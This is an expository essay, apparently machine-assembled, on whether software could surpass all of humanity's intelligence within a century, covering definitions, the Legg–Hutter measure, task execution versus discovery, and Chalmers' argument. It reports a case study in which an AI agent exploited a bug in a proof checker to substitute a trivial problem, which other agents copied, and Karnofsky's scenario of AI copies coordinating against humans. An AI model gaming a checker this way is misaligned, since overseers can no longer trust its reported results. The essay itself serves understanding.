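# Could software become more intelligent than the whole human species within a century?

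## What it would mean to be more intelligent than all of humanity

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system, usually a piece of software, that would far exceed human abilities in virtually all domains. The idea is about as old as the computer. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing warned that a machine able to think might think better than people do, and that "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, places this passage near the start of the idea's history. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write that many of the largest AI organisations now aim to build human-level AI within a decade, and ask what might come after it.

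Most writing on the subject compares software with a single person. Whether software could become more intelligent than all of humanity combined within a century is a harder question.

Whether software could become more intelligent than all of humanity within a century depends on three questions. Does a level of intelligence above that of all humans together exist? Could software reach it? Could software reach it in the next hundred years? Each question assumes a yes to the one before, and people who answer no overall often disagree about which of the three they would answer no to. A philosopher may hold that humans can already understand anything that can be understood, so a greater intelligence could only be faster. An engineer may grant that the level exists but doubt that there will ever be enough chips, energy and data to reach it. Someone else may grant both and expect the work to take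 three centuries. Because all three answers must be yes, the overall probability is also lower than people tend to expect. Anyone who gives 90% to the first question, 90% to the second assuming the first, and 60% to the third assuming both has committed to a little under 49% for the whole.

The whole-species threshold is the level above what all living humans could achieve together if they were well organised and used only tools from before modern AI. The definition assumes good organisation because real humanity puts very little of its effort into any one problem and wastes a good deal of that effort. If a system beat only humanity's actual output, poor human coordination might be the reason. The restriction on tools is explained below. "Achieve" covers both carrying out assigned tasks and making discoveries that nobody asked for, and the answer to this report's question may well differ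 between the two.

### Whom the software has to beat

A system can be compared with an average person, the best individual, a large expert organisation or the whole species. Much of the disagreement about whether a system is "superhuman" comes from people comparing it with different things without saying so.

To be more intelligent than all of humanity, software would have to outperform it across a broad range of tasks. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a modern engine would very probably beat a committee of grandmasters. Yet hardly anyone concludes that the engine is more intelligent than the committee, because it can only play chess. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) points out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers had reworked it.

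By contrast, a broad system could be better than any single scientist at everything a scientist does in a working week, and one copy of it could still lose to a whole research field in a search for a vaccine. The field has thousands of people who follow different hunches at the same time, run separate laboratories, catch one another's mistakes and share results for ten years. Fifty thousand copies of the same software might find a vaccine before the field does.

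Groups are not better than individuals at everything. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* calls corporations superintelligent only in the limited sense that they far outdo any one person on work that splits into many parallel, human-sized pieces. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) does not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligent, because they are not intellects and do much worse than a single human brain at many things, such as real-time conversation.

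This would make "more intelligent than the species" an awkward notion if the species had to act as a committee. Genewein and colleagues avoid the problem by defining a human collective's performance as the best result it could get by any means, whether it gives the job to one brilliant person or to a group of the ideal size. Under that definition, a larger comparator can never do worse than a smaller one inside it, so the four comparators form a rising order.

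### Definitions from Good to Google DeepMind

The statistician I. J. Good gave the subject its founding definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of "any man however clever" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). This definition compares the machine with the cleverest individual, and Good extended the comparison to the whole species with a second argument. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

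The second step has a gap because it compares the machine with individuals, whereas organisations design advanced machines. Bostrom noted in 1998 that a new chip took about 400 engineers. A machine that outdoes each of them individually would not necessarily outdo all 400 working together. Running 400 copies of it would probably close the gap, but that adds an assumption about the price of computing that is not in the definition. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

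Like Good, Bostrom used the most intelligent individual humans as the comparison, but he specified how broad the advantage must be. In 1998 he defined superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses even the most gifted people in nearly every area, from scientific creativity to wisdom and social skills. He left open whether it is conscious and whether it consists of one computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue or something else.

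In his 2014 book *Superintelligence* he went on to distinguish three forms, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. More members or better organisation improve it.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot, however long the animals have.

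Bostrom reserved the term "collective superintelligence" for systems that would vastly outperform any collective that exists now, which excludes today's corporations and governments. This sets the human standard at the best organisation rather than the best individual. He also argued that any one of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually build the other two, so in the long run they could all do the same things.

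In the short run, a faster mind and a larger group perform very differently. In the guide's example of looking up a fact on the internet, a person who worked ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. A group needs tasks that can be divided, and its members must spend effort communicating. The guide tentatively concludes that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, at least as well. One objection is that groups contain varied knowledge and approaches, but the guide responds that one fast system could try different approaches in turn. Quality is harder to assess than speed or numbers because nobody has a good account of what "twice the quality" would mean.

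A few writers have compared AI with the whole species from the start. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe an intelligence explosion as ending in systems whose capabilities far surpass those of "biological humanity as a whole". Like most of these definitions, theirs includes no test for whether a system has reached that level.

Genewein and colleagues come closest to supplying a definition. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The ASI definition excludes AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in only one domain. Millions of copies of one model working in parallel can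 count as a single system. A system that matched human experts in every domain without exceeding them would fall between the two definitions.

They then compare the ASI with a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and accumulated culture of 2010. Such a group is about the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation. The ASI must reliably outperform such groups and finish perhaps ten or more times faster.

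Thirty thousand people working for ten years put in 300,000 person-years. To match those hours in one year, a single expert-level mind would have to run 300,000 times faster than a human, or 300,000 expert-level copies would have to run at human speed. Either might still fall short of the group's results, because the fast mind would have to wait for experiments to finish and the copies might all share the same blind spots.

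Even so, the DeepMind bar is far below the whole species. Thirty thousand people are about one in 270,000 of the eight billion now alive. Headcount exaggerates the gap on any one problem, because the eight-billionth helper adds almost nothing, and the best group of the right size, recruited from everyone, may come close to the best humanity could do. The gap is real in breadth, because humanity works on thousands of problems in the same decade, and a result in one field often makes progress possible in another. A system with just enough computing power to clear the DeepMind bar on one problem a year would finish ten problems in that decade, while humanity worked on thousands. To pass the whole-species threshold, it would need either far more capacity or a kind of thinking that makes the parallel effort unnecessary.

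### Why the human side needs a date

The year 2010 is in a sense arbitrary, but the definition needs a fixed date. People can do more with better tools, schools and textbooks, so the standard "better than humans" changes over time. Without a fixed date, it could never be met, because humans could in principle build a superintelligence, have it do any given task, and count as having matched the machine. Genewein and colleagues rule this out by allowing the group only technology from before modern AI and limiting it to ten years, which they judge too short for it to "first build ASI". The whole-species threshold excludes modern AI tools for the same reason.

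Because the date is frozen, software could pass the threshold while people who use it still do better than the software alone. Genewein and colleagues consider a stricter definition, "human obsolescence", that would exclude this case. A system meets this definition if it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of humans.

Suppose that humanity with 2010 tools can solve 60 of a hundred hard research problems, an AI system working alone can solve 90, and people and the system working together can solve 98. The system passes the fixed-date test but fails the obsolescence test, because people still add eight solutions. Genewein and colleagues think the obsolescence test could be much harder to pass, since humans may be able to amplify themselves with AI far into the superintelligent range. They decided against using it, partly because it invites a misreading.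 Even a system that gained nothing from human thinking would still need people to use it for things they find worthwhile.

The fixed-date definition seems better for a question about a century, because the answer is the same whether one asks in 2030 or in 2100. But a yes is less dramatic than it sounds, because the software would have surpassed humanity as it was on the fixed date, not as it is when the software surpasses it.

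### Putting intelligence on one scale

All these definitions use words like "far" and "virtually all". Legg and Hutter tried to replace them with a number. They start from an informal definition, that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that takes actions. An environment is anything that responds to the actions, by sending back observations and a reward, which is a number showing how well the agent is doing. The Legg–Hutter score of an agent π is then

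$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

$V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter require that no environment gives a total reward of more than 1, so $V$ lies between 0 and 1. The complexity of the environment, $K(\mu)$, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with each extra bit, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. The sum runs over $E$, the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that meet the limit on reward. An agent can be anything that turns a history of observations into actions, so π could in principle be a well-coordinated humanity as well as a program.

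A toy version with three tasks and invented numbers shows how the score behaves. (Real complexities would be much larger.)

| Task | Complexity K | Weight | Reward, generalist | Reward, chess program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press two buttons in turn | 2 | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Continue a number sequence | 4 | 1/16 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Play chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The generalist scores 0.8/4 + 0.6/16 + 0.1/1,024, or about 0.238. The chess program scores 0.1/4 + 0.1/16 + 1/1,024, or about 0.032. The generalist scores more than seven times higher despite being very poor at chess. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue below a very simple program that only keeps a table of which actions have worked well.

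The preference for simple environments comes from Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Legg and Hutter regard its correct use as part of what intelligence is. In an intelligence test, the expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes the measure seriously as an attempt to define intelligence for both humans and machines, but rejects its reliance on Occam's razor.

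No program can compute $K$ exactly, as Legg and Hutter acknowledge, so the score can only be approximated. A more serious problem is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or strictly on the "reference machine" that runs it. Switching machines changes $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter take to be small for any reasonable choice. But $K$ is in an exponent, so a difference of eight bits changes a task's weight by a factor of 256. Suppose another reference machine has chess built in, so that chess has complexity 2 and the button task has complexity 10. The chess program now scores about 0.256 and the generalist about 0.063, which reverses their order even though neither agent has changed.

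Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that, under some choices of weights, any routine a computer can carry out can get arbitrarily close to the top score. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score under the original weights, can fall arbitrarily close to the bottom. Their weights are dominated by an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a chosen routine, but never gives any reward after the first departure from it. They therefore call the score "entirely subjective", and Hutter is one of its two inventors. Nobody has yet found a principled way to say which reference machine is the natural one, though a defender can fairly object that such weights are perverse and that no sensible person would choose them.

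*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds the objection that an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. This bears directly on the whole-species threshold because the tasks that would separate a superintelligence from a well-organised humanity, such as curing a disease or finding a new physical theory, are presumably far more complex and so barely affect the score.

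The choice of weights matters less for a comparison with humanity than it might seem. If one agent does better than another on every task, it gets the higher score under any weights, so the dispute over reference machines doesn't affect the result. The weights matter when each side wins on some tasks, as with today's AI, whose abilities Genewein and colleagues expect to stay uneven relative to human ones. They use the score only loosely, to support the idea that intelligence forms a continuum that includes both AGI and ASI, and they suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the set to tasks of present or future human interest. Even then, a standard of "virtually all tasks" leaves open how much the exceptions count. A system that beat humanity at 95% of such tasks and lost at the other 5% would be more intelligent or not depending on how much those 5% matter,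 and no formula has settled that.

### Why the threshold matters for catastrophic risk, and where it does not

Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe often start from the premise that machines will far outstrip human intelligence. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, opens with Good's intelligence explosion and goes on to the risk of disaster. Readers who reject the premise often reject the conclusion too, but Holden Karnofsky's argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, doesn't need software that passes the whole-species threshold. He assumes AI systems that can do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training such a system costs far more than running it. Using cost estimates from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, and supposing that the first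 such system arrives around 2036, he calculates that the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google and about 5–10% of the world's working-age population, before the copies had earned any money to pay for more. If they coordinated against humans, he thinks, they could win by numbers and resources. He sets aside whether they would, and the cost estimates could be well off. Three hundred million copies, each no cleverer than a capable human colleague, would outnumber DeepMind's hypothetical group of experts by about ten thousand to one.

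## Why executing tasks and making discoveries are separate questions

Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies would each do what a remote worker does, mostly finishing jobs that somebody else has described. Humanity also does work that nobody assigned. Physicists studying heat engines came up with the concept of entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, which let them ask questions that nobody could have put into words without it. Software might overtake humanity at assigned jobs long before it does so at this kind of work, if it ever does.

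Task execution means doing well at a task whose goal and test of success someone else has fixed in advance. Open-ended discovery means continually producing new problems, concepts and explanations that nobody specified in advance and that others can learn from. In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) make a similar distinction using the idea of a frame, which consists of the concepts available for describing a problem, the range of solutions under consideration and the criteria for success. Task execution searches within a frame, while discovery changes it. Cao and Yang add that the headline measures of AI progress are weak tests of discovery, because a benchmark has to supply the task, the permitted form of an answer and the standard of success before anyone can run it.

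People spend most of their working lives executing tasks too. A student in an exam answers questions a teacher chose, in terms the teacher taught, and the teacher marks the answers.

### Sorting a case

A case is task execution if someone other than the people or system being assessed chose the problem, fixed the vocabulary for writing down solutions, and supplied the verifier, which is whatever checks whether an output is correct or good. It is an act of discovery if the people or system being assessed did all three themselves and others can learn from the result. Open-ended discovery requires a continuing supply of such acts.

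| Case | Who chose the problem? | Who fixed the vocabulary? | Who supplied the verifier? | Half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program plays Go | The program's developers | The inventors of Go (board, stones, legal moves) | The inventors of Go (rules for winning) | Task execution |
| People invent Go | The inventors | The inventors | The inventors, then generations of players | Discovery |
| A program predicts a protein's shape | Biologists | Biologists (a sequence goes in, a structure comes out) | Biologists (comparison with measured structures) | Task execution |
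| Scientists conceive of molecular biology | The scientists | The scientists | The scientists, over decades of results | Discovery |

The two protein cases involve the same molecules but are very different achievements. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, observes that people generally give a predictive model such as AlphaFold a problem, a fixed representation of inputs and outputs, selected training data and a measure of success. The model does not have to choose the scientific question or revise the concepts of its field. In 1900 nobody could have set the task of predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, because nobody knew that a protein is a chain of amino acids in a definite order. Biologists and chemists first had to develop that idea, and the idea that a molecule's shape explains what it does in a cell.

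Many cases are mixed. A mathematician who proves a famous old conjecture did not choose the problem, and the standard of proof already existed, but she may have had to invent a new kind of object to prove it. King's own robot scientist, Adam, formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to decide between them and ran them, but people had picked the field and the logical language for the hypotheses. For these cases, it seems more useful to report the three answers separately than to force a single verdict.

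Cao and Yang use a similar set of questions to sort AI systems into four levels. Chatbots that answer directly are on the lowest level. The second level holds systems that propose solutions, check them against a fixed verifier and try again, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which improves computer programs this way. Systems on the third level can extend their own vocabulary within human-set limits. A system on the fourth level would detect that its concepts were inadequate, invent better ones, keep them for later use and revise its own standards of success. As of July 2026, Cao and Yang place no existing system on that level. The placements are their own judgements, and they say their framework is conceptual and needs controlled experiments.

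### Novelty that an observer can learn from

The sorting test is about where a frame came from. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) instead look only at what a system produces. They call a system open-ended to a particular observer if it produces a sequence of artifacts that the observer finds both novel and learnable. An artifact can be anything, such as a theorem, an aircraft design or a way of playing a game. The observer watches the artifacts arrive and tries to predict later ones.

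Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's error in predicting artifact number $T$ after seeing the first $t$ artifacts, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over chance. The system is novel if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

In words, suppose that the observer stops learning at some point. However far ahead she then looks, an artifact that is even harder for her to predict comes later still. The system is learnable if

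$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

So the more of the history she has seen, the better she predicts any given future artifact. Both conditions hold, for example, if her error equals the number of steps ahead she is predicting. After seeing ten artifacts, her error is 2 for the twelfth and 10 for the twentieth, and it keeps growing for later ones. After fifteen, her error for the twentieth falls to 5.

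Hughes and colleagues use a television to show why novelty and learnability are both necessary. A set that displays random static is learnable, because the viewer gradually works out how often each shade appears. After that, the only surprises left are ones she could not have avoided, so the static has no novelty. If someone keeps switching the set to a new channel, each with its own arbitrary pattern of noise, every switch brings something new. But the earlier channels don't help her predict the next one, so the sequence is not learnable. Under a definition based on novelty alone, the switching television would count as an inventor.

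The formulas are very demanding if read literally, so they are better as an ideal than as a practical test of a real research programme. The novelty condition requires future results to keep getting harder to predict from what people know today, so a science whose future results were all equally hard to predict would fail it. Learnability requires every artifact to help predict every later one, but many good papers don't help at all in predicting next year's.

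Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that keeps designing new aircraft. A mouse would find the designs novel but could learn nothing from them. A student of aerospace engineering would find them both novel and learnable. An alien with a vast knowledge of flight would understand them but might find nothing new. Similarly, if software went so far beyond people that no human could follow its results, it would stop being open-ended for human observers, even if other machines could still learn from it. Anyone comparing software with humanity therefore has to specify who is meant to do the learning.

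Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the time span considered. DeepMind's AdA, an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants, kept gaining new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off. Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended with a horizon of one month. Human technology has been producing novelties for thousands of years.

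They also count AlphaGo as open-ended, if the artifacts are the successive strategies it developed during training. Its moves surprised professionals, and people who studied its games improved their results against it, but further training then produced strategies that beat them again. *Artificial Scientific Discovery*, Norelli's doctoral thesis (2023), sets a stricter standard. Norelli built a similar program for the board game Othello and had it play a former world champion. He concluded that something counts as knowledge only if it can be passed on to other people, and that AlphaGo cannot write a book on Go that would help human players improve. Players can imitate AlphaGo's moves, but they have to work out the reasons themselves.

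So AlphaGo is open-ended under Hughes and colleagues' definition and a case of task execution under the sorting test. These classifications are compatible. Hughes and colleagues call AlphaGo's superhuman intelligence narrow, and they attribute its novel and learnable play largely to the fact that humans invented the game. Open-ended discovery, as defined above, requires both a stream of results that stays novel and learnable and a system that finds its own problems, concepts and standards.

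In the same 2024 paper, Hughes and colleagues judged that foundation models, the large models trained on very broad data that underlie today's chatbots, were not open-ended. They reasoned as they had about the static. Because developers trained such a model on a fixed collection of data, an observer who could learn the patterns in that collection would eventually have nothing left to learn from the model. People might still find it endlessly novel, but only because the collection is so broad that they forget earlier parts before they reach the end. Hughes and colleagues expected progress from larger fixed datasets alone to level off soon, and proposed combining foundation models with methods that generate and test new material.

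That 2024 judgement doesn't settle whether today's systems meet Hughes and colleagues' definition, because developers have since changed how they build them. Genewein and colleagues note that training by trial and error on generated tasks has taken on a major role, and that models now use tools and apply extra computing power to working through a problem. Hughes and colleagues allowed for some of these changes, acknowledging that regular retraining on new data, or an outside check on what a model produces, would weaken their argument.

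### New concepts, and how anyone can tell which are good

Cao and Yang ask what a system would have to do internally to keep producing such a stream, and they identify two gaps in current AI. The vocabulary gap is the difficulty of inventing new basic concepts and keeping them for reuse, rather than recombining concepts people have supplied. The verifier gap is the difficulty of judging whether a new concept is worth keeping when no existing test can measure its value.

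They define a useful concept by the work it saves. Take a family of tasks $F$ and a language $\mathcal{L}$ for writing solutions. Add a new concept $\pi$ to get the language $\mathcal{L}'$. Write $L^B(f)$ for the length of the shortest solution to task $f$ that a search with budget $B$ can find. Then the concept must satisfy

$$L_{\mathcal{L}}(\pi) + \sum_{f \in F} L^B_{\mathcal{L}'}(f) < \sum_{f \in F} L^B_{\mathcal{L}}(f)$$

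The concept's definition and all the solutions that use it must together be shorter than all the solutions without it. Suppose ten tasks each have a solution 30 symbols long, and the concept takes 50 symbols to define but shortens each solution to 10. The total falls from 300 symbols to 150. For one task alone, the concept would raise the total from 30 to 60, so it is worth having only if it is useful repeatedly.

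Cao and Yang also require the concept to let the search solve some tasks it couldn't solve before. If a search can find solutions of at most 40 symbols, it can't solve a task that takes 90 symbols in the old language, but it can if the new concept cuts that to 25. But Cao and Yang count the length as infinite when the search finds no solution. If the family includes even one task that the search couldn't solve before, the right-hand side of the inequality is infinite, and any concept that makes the whole family solvable passes, however long its definition. The inequality is therefore a useful test only when applied to tasks that were already solvable.

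To illustrate the vocabulary gap, Cao and Yang imagine showing five apples, seven chairs and three people to a model that has never seen any mathematics. They ask whether it would form the concept of number by itself and use it from then on, and they say that no current system does this. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but only on scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. They connect this with a hypothesis they call the abstraction barrier, which is that systems trained mainly on the products of human thought may be unable to get beyond human concepts.

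Neither example would be a fair test of software against one person, since no individual got from pre-Newtonian writing to general relativity either. As Genewein and colleagues say, it took a society-wide effort over millennia to reach the present understanding of the world. Their example suggests that forming concepts is slow and collective, which is a reason to compare software with the species here, but it doesn't show that machines cannot do it. DreamCoder, a program that Cao and Yang discuss, already forms concepts in a limited way. It solves programming tasks, turns recurring fragments of code into reusable functions, and uses the enlarged library to solve later tasks. People still choose the kinds of task and supply the means of checking the solutions.

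The verifier gap has a milder and a more severe form. In the milder form, a verifier exists but is slow or expensive. For example, people agree on what it means for a drug to work, but finding out can take years of clinical trials. A system can rely on a surrogate, a faster or less expensive estimate of the eventual result, as long as people correct the estimate whenever real results come in.

In the severe form there is no verifier yet. The concept of entropy proved its worth through the theories and technologies people developed with its help, not through a test that already existed, and many of the questions it answers could not have been asked before it. Cao and Yang think human science partly copes with this by having many researchers follow their curiosity in directions that look unpromising by current standards. It becomes clear only later which ideas were fruitful. Suppose one new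 concept in a thousand turns out to be valuable, and only after twenty years of use. A field that keeps using a thousand concepts for that long can expect one success, but a system that discards every concept that has brought no benefit within a month will discard the valuable one too.

Two early programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat show how easily a search for discoveries can go wrong without a reliable verifier. His Automated Mathematician (AM) looked for interesting mathematical concepts by making small changes to short computer programs, and it seemed remarkably inventive. Cao and Yang recount that Lenat later attributed much of this to the programming language, in which random changes often happened to produce meaningful mathematics. His next program, Eurisko, could also revise its own rules for judging what was worth pursuing. Some of those rules survived because they gained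 undeserved credit under the criterion meant to score them. An observer's impression that a program has come up with something new is therefore weak evidence that it has.

### How the split changes the answer

In a task with a fixed verifier, such as Go, a program can learn by playing against itself. The rules determine which side won, and the program adjusts to make the winning moves more likely. No human has to demonstrate good play or even recognise it. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, learned this way from scratch, and Norelli used it as the starting point for his own program. In each round of training, such a program looks ahead to find better moves than its first guess, then trains on those moves so that the next search starts from a better guess. Human examples don't limit this process, because the verifier works just as well when both sides play better than any person.

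Cao and Yang observe that AI-assisted discovery has advanced fastest where results can be checked formally and automatically with few resources, as in code, mathematics and algorithm design. So for task execution, the main doubts about passing the whole-species threshold concern computing power, the speed of experiments and how many kinds of task have a good enough verifier. A weak verifier can spoil the result even in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and other agents quickly adopted the trick. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers, but they had no power to stop it.

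Discovery has no equivalent of the final score in Go. A system can learn from the record of past discoveries, but that record mostly contains finished ideas. Hughes and colleagues note that people seldom write down neatly how an idea developed, and Cao and Yang similarly complain that training data shows concepts being used but hardly ever being formed. Norelli illustrates the problem with Timothy B. Lee's thought experiment about a physics student. As an undergraduate, she scores higher on tests with every textbook she reads, and anyone who extrapolated from her scores would expect her to surpass Einstein. Her progress levels off when she starts a doctorate, because the remaining books mostly rephrase what she knows and none contains what she needs next.

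The human side of the comparison also differs between tasks and discoveries. Humanity can give an assigned task to its best person or team, but nobody can pick the team for a discovery in advance, because nobody knows yet what the problem is. Discovery has gone on for centuries among billions of people, most of whom never met, and most of the concepts people use today came from earlier generations. Software inherits those concepts too, through its training data. A fair comparison would give both sides the same knowledge to start with and measure which adds to it faster.

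This exposes a limit in the standard that Genewein and colleagues set for superintelligence, which requires a system to beat a hypothetical group of experts. Those experts may well invent new concepts as they work on a problem, so the standard goes beyond routine work. But somebody has already chosen the problem, so a system could beat such groups every time without ever finding a problem worth giving them.

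Success at set tasks is limited evidence about the ability to make discoveries. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) notes that a method specific to games like chess, such as working through the tree of possible moves, can be enough to beat the best human chess players. The whole-species threshold requires both task execution and discovery, so the probability that software passes it cannot be higher than the probability of the less likely of the two. Someone who gives task execution 80% and discovery 30% can give the whole at most 30%.

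### Whether discovery is only a harder search

Someone could accept all of this and still deny that executing tasks and making discoveries are separate questions, because "solve this open problem" and "make an important discovery" are both tasks. Genewein and colleagues list recent mathematical results from AI, including a reported proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Anyone who defends the distinction has to admit that an assigned task can produce new mathematics.

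Genewein and colleagues also provide a theoretical basis for the objection. If intelligence is search, then prediction is a search through hypotheses and planning is a search through courses of action. A suitable open-ended search would keep getting better at everything as it received more computing power. In principle, a search through all computer programs already includes every concept that a program can express. Cao and Yang's definition also supports the objection. They define a new concept as one that makes a task solvable within a budget, which implies that the task might be solvable without the concept if the budget were large enough.

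Some historical support also comes from BACON, a series of programs that Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and others developed in the 1970s and 1980s to find laws in tables of numbers. BACON combined the measured quantities in different ways and checked whether any ratio, product or difference stayed constant. Jupiter, for example, is about 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is and takes 11.86 years to orbit it. The cube of 5.2 and the square of 11.86 are both about 141. The same relation, Kepler's third law, holds for the other planets. King regards BACON as important because it broke part of scientific discovery down into steps that a machine could carry out.

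In this example, though, someone had already chosen to put distance and period in the table and decided that a constant ratio would count as success. Only search remained. According to the objection, discovery is search with a good enough evaluator, and the hard part is obtaining the evaluator. "Find a concept that will reorganise biology in fifty years" is phrased as a task, but nobody can score the attempts this year. That wouldn't matter to an unlimited search, which could try everything. Real searches have limits, and Genewein and colleagues stress that brute force fails in nearly every domain beyond toy problems. A practical search needs built-in assumptions about where to look, and the same researchers add that these assumptions typically limit how good the system can become. Once it reaches that limit, more computing power no longer helps.

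A surrogate evaluator may still be enough. Human scientists have no reliable way to recognise a fruitful concept either. They rely on curiosity, elegance, colleagues' opinions and what funders will pay for, and science has still advanced. Hughes and colleagues argue that foundation models have learned human notions of what is interesting from their training data, so software might start with judgement about as good as ours and run far more searches with it. But a system that searches harder also finds more ways to satisfy a flawed evaluator without doing anything useful, as Eurisko's rules did. King believes that progress towards machines capable of Nobel-quality discoveries is ahead of schedule, but he still rates human scientists above AI at telling important questions from merely tractable ones.

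The objection succeeds against the idea that discovery requires something beyond computation, but the distinction between executing tasks and making discoveries never depended on that idea. The objection has less force against the claim that the two require different evidence, because a system's excellent results when people supply the evaluator don't establish how well it would do without one.

### Reflecting on goals is a different matter

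The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon also divide intelligence in two, and their division is easy to confuse with this one. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, sets out their view and replies to it. Instrumental intelligence is the ability to reason in the service of whatever goal one has. General intelligence is the whole range of human cognitive abilities, which they take to include the ability to question whether one's goals are worth having.

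Müller and Cannon were responding to an argument that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. The argument assumes that superintelligence is possible and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, however destructive. They reply that "intelligence" means different things in these two assumptions. Superintelligence involves general intelligence, they say, but only instrumental intelligence can go with any goal. They argue that a machine with general intelligence that wanted only to make paperclips could ask whether paperclips matter more than people, and might change its mind. Häggström answers that the machine would judge any new goal by the goal it already has, so it would nearly always decide to keep making paperclips. He also doubts that any intelligence exists beyond the instrumental kind, since all the reasoning in his examples serves some goal.

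Whether a machine can make discoveries does not depend on whether it can question its goals. Häggström's machine could invent a new branch of physics to get more paperclips without questioning why it wants them. It would have chosen the research problem and created the concepts itself, and for a long time it could learn very little from the number of paperclips about which of its early ideas were any good. Conversely, a chess professional might conclude that winning games is a poor aim in life and go to work for a charity. She would have reflected on her goals without discovering anything that others could learn from.

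## Arguments that there is room above humanity

Software can become more intelligent than humanity only if such intelligence is possible. Philosophers and AI researchers have given several reasons to think it is. Most of their arguments compare software with a single human, so they need a further step before they apply to eight billion people working together.

### From human level to far beyond it

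In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's intelligence explosion argument as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He uses "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human (the equivalence premise).
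2. If there is, there will soon be AI+ (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++ (the amplification premise).
4. So there will be AI++.

Each step assumes that no obstacle, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to continue, stops intelligent systems from using their abilities. Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. So even if the argument is sound, AI++ could take more than a century.

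Chalmers defends the equivalence premise mainly by appealing to brain emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine whose parts obey physical laws, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that the simulation will then be a human-level AI. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain exploits quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could build a machine that exploits the same processes. If Penrose is right, a program on an ordinary computer still couldn't reproduce them, so this reply defends artificial intelligence in general but not software. Chalmers also thinks Penrose's arguments fail. John Searle objects that a simulated brain might behave intelligently without understanding anything, but this matters less here because the whole-species threshold is a level of achievement.

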